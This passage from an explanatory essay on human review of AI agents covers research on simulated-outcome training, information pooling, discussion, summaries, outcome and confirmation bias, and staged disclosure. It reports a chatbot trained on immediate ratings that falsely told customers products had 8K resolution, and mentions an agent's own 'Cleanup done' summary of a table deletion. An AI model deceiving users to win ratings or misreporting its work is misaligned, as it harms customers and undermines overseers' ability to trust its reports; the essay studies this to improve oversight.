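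This removes the benefit of overselling a product, but the simulator's mistakes can still do harm. If the simulator wrongly treated every backup as complete, an agent that deleted tables with three-week-old backups would still get good ratings.

In the main experiment, the chatbot had access to the price and eight features of each of three products, and a simulated customer had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. Utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the customer bought a product that failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training with simulated outcomes raised both satisfaction and utility.

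They then tested two versions of the chatbot on 100 people each. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. They counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
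| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People who used the first chatbot would on average have been better off buying nothing, yet they were initially just as satisfied as people who used the second. Initial ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the second chatbot.

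The differences are large, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios. The chatbots' answers were written in advance, so participants in the same scenario read much the same text, and the 200 participants' responses are not fully independent evidence. However, Liang and colleagues report that the second chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios.

The training feedback came from a larger Llama model that played both the customer and the evaluator. The study therefore shows that a chatbot trained this way can mislead people, but not that training on people's own ratings would have produced such a chatbot. The misleading chatbot's first rating was only 0.05 points higher, well within the range of chance. Feedback from real users might have rewarded exaggeration much less. The result looks like deceptive inflation with respect to the simulated evaluator, but there is only weak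 evidence that misleading the human participants raised the score.

The training covered only shopping, but the benefit also carried over to other tasks. On TrustLLM, a collection of tests of AI trustworthiness, average accuracy on questions that test for made-up information was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.50 after training on simulated outcomes.

If an agent deletes a table, a simulation could show the user what happens when a customer asks about last week's order. The simulator would need data on how old the backup is, and somebody would have to think of simulating that request. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture the consequences of long, multi-stage tasks. Hindsight can also bias evaluators, who may mark down a sensible decision because it happened to turn out badly.

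## Is it better to give reviewers the same information first?

Most of the methods so far try to correct for differences in what reviewers saw, but a team could remove those differences instead. In the case of the deleted table, the company could send the command log, the ticket and the backup record to the user, the engineer and the manager, and ask for verdicts only after all three had read them. The engineer would no longer object merely because she hadn't seen the ticket. If she and the manager still disagreed, the likely cause would be a difference in skill or standards, or a mistake, and the company could work on that instead of collecting more documents.

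Sharing a file also makes the reviewers' errors more alike. If the file doesn't give the age of the backup, every reviewer will overlook it. The shared file should therefore include everything in the separate views.

### Testing how much disagreement comes from missing documents

A team can measure how much missing material affects verdicts by asking reviewers to judge from what they usually see, then giving them the rest and asking again. Disagreements that disappear probably came from the missing material, while those that remain come from skill, standards, error, or gaps in the record that nobody can fill.

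The test needs a comparison group, because people sometimes change their answers for no reason. Suppose an engineer judges 200 deletions from the logs and a manager judges them from the tickets. Both then judge all 200 again, using all the documents for a random half and only what they had before for the other half.

| Second round | Disagreed both times | Disagreed, then agreed | Agreed, then disagreed | Agreed both times |
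|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 10 | 30 | 5 | 55 |
| Same documents as before | 32 | 8 | 6 | 54 |

Disagreements fall from 40 to 15 when reviewers see all the documents and from 40 to 38 when they see no new ones, so the documents account for a reduction of about 23. Counting only the 30 disagreements that closed with the documents would overstate their effect, because eight also closed in the half without new documents.

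The second verdicts should be private. If the manager knows that the engineer rejected a deletion, he may defer to her without learning anything from the log. People may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the documents look less important than they are. A team can check for this by giving the whole file to similar reviewers who haven't yet judged the action.

The earlier question about what each command did can help sort the remaining disagreements. Reviewers who describe the action the same way but still disagree probably have different standards.

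### Why discussion is a poor substitute for documents

A seemingly simpler option is to have the reviewers meet and tell one another what they know. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested this kind of discussion. Groups of four students chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each.

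In some groups, everyone read all the information. In the others, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of its eight good points. Every good point was on somebody's sheet, so the group could have pieced together all the information by sharing what they had read. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*.

| What the students read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
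|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Partial sheets, all favouring the same rival | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Partial sheets, half favouring each rival | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Groups with partial sheets chose the best candidate, A, less often than they would have by guessing, and fewer of their members favoured A after discussion than before. Stasser and Titus had expected groups that disagreed more at the start to do better, but they didn't. Seven of the groups with partial sheets chose A, and each happened to include at least two people who already preferred A before the discussion.

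One explanation is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, a fact known to n people comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each member independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four members comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to one comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to argue for what they already prefer. After the discussion, students with partial sheets remembered more good points of the winning candidate, most of which everyone had read beforehand.

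The students had to hand in their sheets before the discussion and rely on memory, whereas reviewers could keep the documents in front of them. The best candidate was also partly a matter of taste, since a third of the fully informed students initially preferred someone else. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) dealt with the second problem in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by giving each characteristic a numerical rating and paying people for the best choice, but their groups still did worse than guessing.

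In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that groups of three spent more time discussing facts that all members knew, but only the amount of discussion of the other facts affected the quality of the decision. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) conclude in *Process gains in group decision making* that the main problem seems to be that groups exchange too little information overall, not that they favour shared facts. They also found that groups sometimes failed even when nothing had gone wrong in the discussion.

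For reviewers of AI agents, this favours sharing the documents themselves. If they need to meet, each reviewer could present any information the others may lack before anyone announces a verdict.

### Discussion among reviewers with the same record

Discussion may be more useful for the disagreements that remain once everyone has the same material. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) had three annotators per language judge whether English and Spanish audio clips were toxic. Most of the 1,954 clips lasted a few seconds. All three annotators had the same clip, but they were unanimous on only 66% of the clips. Two agreed on another 32%, and each gave a different answer on the remaining 2%.

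The annotators then looked at the majority answer for each clip and flagged any they disputed. They discussed 7% of the clips as a group. In the final labels, eight clips had no consensus and 40 were marked "cannot say". The annotators also judged whether clips mentioned a demographic group, and eventually agreed on all but one clip.

Discussion itself settled only a small part of the initial disagreement. The annotators initially disagreed on 34% of clips, so at least 27% of all clips had a disagreement that nobody asked to discuss. Some dissenters probably noticed a mistake of their own, but others may have thought the clip wasn't worth an argument. There was no answer key, so the study couldn't measure whether the final labels were more accurate. Discussion also couldn't supply missing context, so the annotators couldn't tell whether an insult in one clip was a joke.

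Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a more structured kind of discussion in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, with AI models as the participants. Two strong models independently answered questions from three sets of very difficult academic problems, and the researchers kept the 620 cases where exactly one model was right. A weaker model then had to choose an answer.

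In ordinary debate, each strong model defends its original answer throughout. In the new method, the two models try to find the truth together:

1. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the *crux*, the particular premise or step on which they differ.
2. Each reconsiders its confidence in the two answers.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and explains why.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five rounds.

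The judge was right 19.6% of the time without help, 49.2% after a debate, and 62.1% after a collaborative discussion. Debate helped less than having the judge read independent arguments from both models, which made it right 57.0% of the time. Always following the stronger model would have made it right 64.6% of the time, but the judge had no way of knowing which model was stronger.

The two models reached agreement in about 98% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer almost every time. Most of the judge's remaining errors were therefore cases where both models had agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the judges were right about 38% of the time, compared with about 57% when the judges read independent arguments. Claude alone was right on 63.6% of these questions,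 so the discussion had often led it to abandon a correct answer.

Everyone in this experiment had the same question, so it tests the effect of differences in ability rather than the effect of missing documents. The experiment also gives a good reason to keep the verdicts from before a discussion, because a company that stores only the final consensus can't tell whether the engineer persuaded the manager or gave up arguing.

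Arguments from both sides may help even without a long exchange. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that human judges were 10% more accurate with two AI advisers arguing opposite sides than with a single adviser. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics who started with the wrong view. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested AI judges and found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, while removing the later rebuttals changed little. A team might therefore get much of the benefit by asking for one written objection to each verdict and then collecting private votes.

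### Summaries and the people who write them

Few reviewers have time to read a log of several hundred steps, so a team may give everyone a summary instead. Siro and colleagues tried this in the second phase of their film experiment. Raters judged the same 40 replies with short background text in place of the earlier conversation. The table shows agreement between raters (kappa).

| What raters saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
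|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| The full history | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request, in the user's own words | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| A statement by GPT-4 of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Reviewers agreed more when they were shown the user's own request than when they were shown the whole conversation, and the request took much less time to read. A simple keyword search found the request by matching phrases such as "looking for". This method probably worked well because people in these conversations usually wanted the same kind of film throughout. It would work badly if a user changed an agent's instructions halfway through a task.

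High agreement may also mean only that everyone relied on the same sentence. Siro and colleagues note that raters who saw the request often agreed on a label that may not have been the most accurate. Raters said the summaries left out the user's emotions, and the GPT-4 texts sometimes got the order of events wrong.

The choice of background may also have changed the verdicts. Raters judged 60% of the replies (24 of 40) not useful when they saw the user's request, but 45% (18 of 40) when they saw GPT-4's summary. Chance could explain that difference. But whoever writes a summary decides what the reviewers can object to, and if they all read the same one, none of them will notice what it omits. "Cleanup done" is also a summary, written by the agent under review. A safer summary would link each statement to the part of the log that supports it and list the documents it leaves out, but some reviewers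 should still read the originals.

### When more information makes verdicts worse

True information can distort a verdict. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The descriptions gave the students everything relevant that the decision maker had known, including the risks. The students rated the same decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the treatment succeeded than when it failed.

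In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of the experiment with 692 people. Each participant read about a man with heart disease who had an operation that kills 8% of patients. People told that the operation had succeeded gave the decision to operate an average rating of 1.78, while those told that it had failed gave it 0.68. Most participants thought the outcome should count, so they may have understood the question differently from the researchers. But even among the 44 people who said it shouldn't count, the average rating was 1.71 for success and 0.96 for failure.

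Baron and Hershey separate what the actor knew from what the judge knows. If a reviewer can't tell whether the agent checked for a backup before deleting the table, a successful recovery is some evidence that it did. If the log shows that it never checked, the backup was luck and shouldn't improve the verdict on the decision. The company should therefore ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the agent knew, and separately how much harm it did. Reviewers need to know the outcome only for the second question. The shopping chatbot's evaluators needed to see outcomes because they had to judge whether the advice had served the customer.

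An AI system's own answer can also influence how people read the evidence. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated a probability for each of a question's two possible answers. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right most of the time, and stated their probabilities again. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final probabilities.

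People's confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they read it and rose again after they did research, even on questions GPT-4 had got wrong. The research helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong. Some participants said they had concluded that the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it.

That reasoning can be sound. Suppose a person thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that research exposes a wrong answer 20% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding no contradiction should then raise their confidence to 79%. But across many wrong answers, research would reduce confidence to zero in a fifth of cases, so average confidence should fall from 75% to 63%. In the experiment it rose, so the participants must have given too much weight to supporting evidence or to the lack of contradictions, perhaps because they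 overestimated how thorough their searches were.

Half the participants also received six research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, not a significant difference. Everyone could have scored 75% by copying GPT-4. For the wrong answers, experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to help, so the result is little evidence of what good guidance could do.

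A complete file can also be too long. Stasser and Titus's fully informed students had 48 facts to remember, and after the discussion they recalled fewer of the winning candidate's bad points than before. Stasser and Titus suggest that the students were overloaded and coped by focusing on what favoured the front-runner. The log of an agent's run may contain several times as many facts.

### Recording a verdict at each stage

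*Staged disclosure* lets reviewers see the full record while preserving the verdicts they would have given with less information. The team reveals the material in steps and records a verdict before each new step. For the deleted table, the steps might be as follows.

1. The reviewer reads the user's instructions and the log up to the deletion, including any ticket the agent had read, and judges whether the decision was reasonable.
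2. The reviewer reads any documents the agent could have consulted but didn't, and judges whether it should have looked.
3. The reviewer learns what happened to the data and judges the harm.
4. The reviewer reads the agent's closing message and judges whether it was honest.

Reviewers can change an earlier answer, but the team keeps the original and records which document led to the change. If a reviewer approves the decision at the first step and rejects it after learning that the backup failed, the team can ask whether the failure revealed a flaw in the decision or only made it look worse.

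Recording a verdict early may also make people more resistant to outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students judged both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. For the heart operation, their ratings of the success and the failure differed by about 0.6 points, compared with 1.1 in the replication, where each person saw only one version. This is only weak evidence, because the original sample was very small and the two studies had different participants. Repeating an earlier answer would also do harm if reviewers stuck to an approval after reading a log that should have changed their minds.

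Giving a first verdict doesn't prevent confirmation bias. Recchia and colleagues' participants all stated a probability before they saw the AI's answer, and their confidence in its wrong answers still rose. Showing reviewers the agent's account last might work better, because they would examine the evidence before they knew which conclusion the account supported. The experiment didn't test this, since no participant did the research first.

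In clinical trials, a doctor who has examined a patient may report a heart attack, and a central committee often then decides from selected records whether it meets the trial's definition. The committee usually doesn't know which treatment the patient received, so its hopes for the new drug can't affect the decision. But the doctor may have noticed something that isn't in the records, and the committee depends on whoever selected them. If the doctor and committee disagree, the committee could ask for the missing material and record a second verdict, still without learning which treatment the patient received.

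The intermediate verdicts are useful for the statistical methods too, because they show how the same person judges with and without a document.

### More reviewers or better-informed ones

Reading a full record takes time that a team could spend collecting more verdicts. In the experiment on approving an agent's next step, five people could judge from the full log in roughly the time that eleven needed to judge from the short description. If the reviewers' errors were independent, a majority of the five would be right 89% of the time and a majority of the eleven 68% of the time, though shared errors would probably narrow the gap.

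In general, the choice depends on the budget. Suppose a verdict takes c minutes and the team can spend T minutes on each action, so it gets T/c verdicts. By the earlier formula for reviewers who share a view, the expected squared error of their average rating is

b² + σ²c / T,

where b is the error they share because of the view and σ² is the variance of their personal errors. Let σ be 1. A quick view takes one minute and has a shared error of 0.5, while a full view takes ten minutes and has a shared error of 0.1. With 20 minutes per action, the quick view is better, with an error of 0.30 against 0.51. With an hour, the full view is better, with 0.18 against 0.27. The two are equal at 37.5 minutes.

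Few teams would spend that long on one action. But when a team trains a reward model, personal errors also average out across similar actions, while the shared error remains. A large training set is therefore a reason to give reviewers the fuller view, provided the team can still label enough kinds of action. This fits the Skywork-Reward-V2 result, where better-informed annotators produced a better reward model.

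Time alone doesn't produce good verdicts. Recchia and colleagues' participants each did about 16 hours of research and were no more accurate than the AI they were checking. Bell and colleagues' annotators spent 30 to 45 seconds on each clip, or 8 to 12 hours per annotator, and limited the extra work by discussing only the clips that someone had flagged.

Staged verdicts can show which kinds of action need a fuller review. Suppose reviewers who approve an email after reading only the agent's message still approve it 98% of the time after reading the log, but do so only 70% of the time for deletions. The team could then have reviewers judge most emails from the message alone and give them the complete file for every deletion. It should also pick some emails at random for a full review, because reviewers who read only the message can't flag a problem that the message leaves out.
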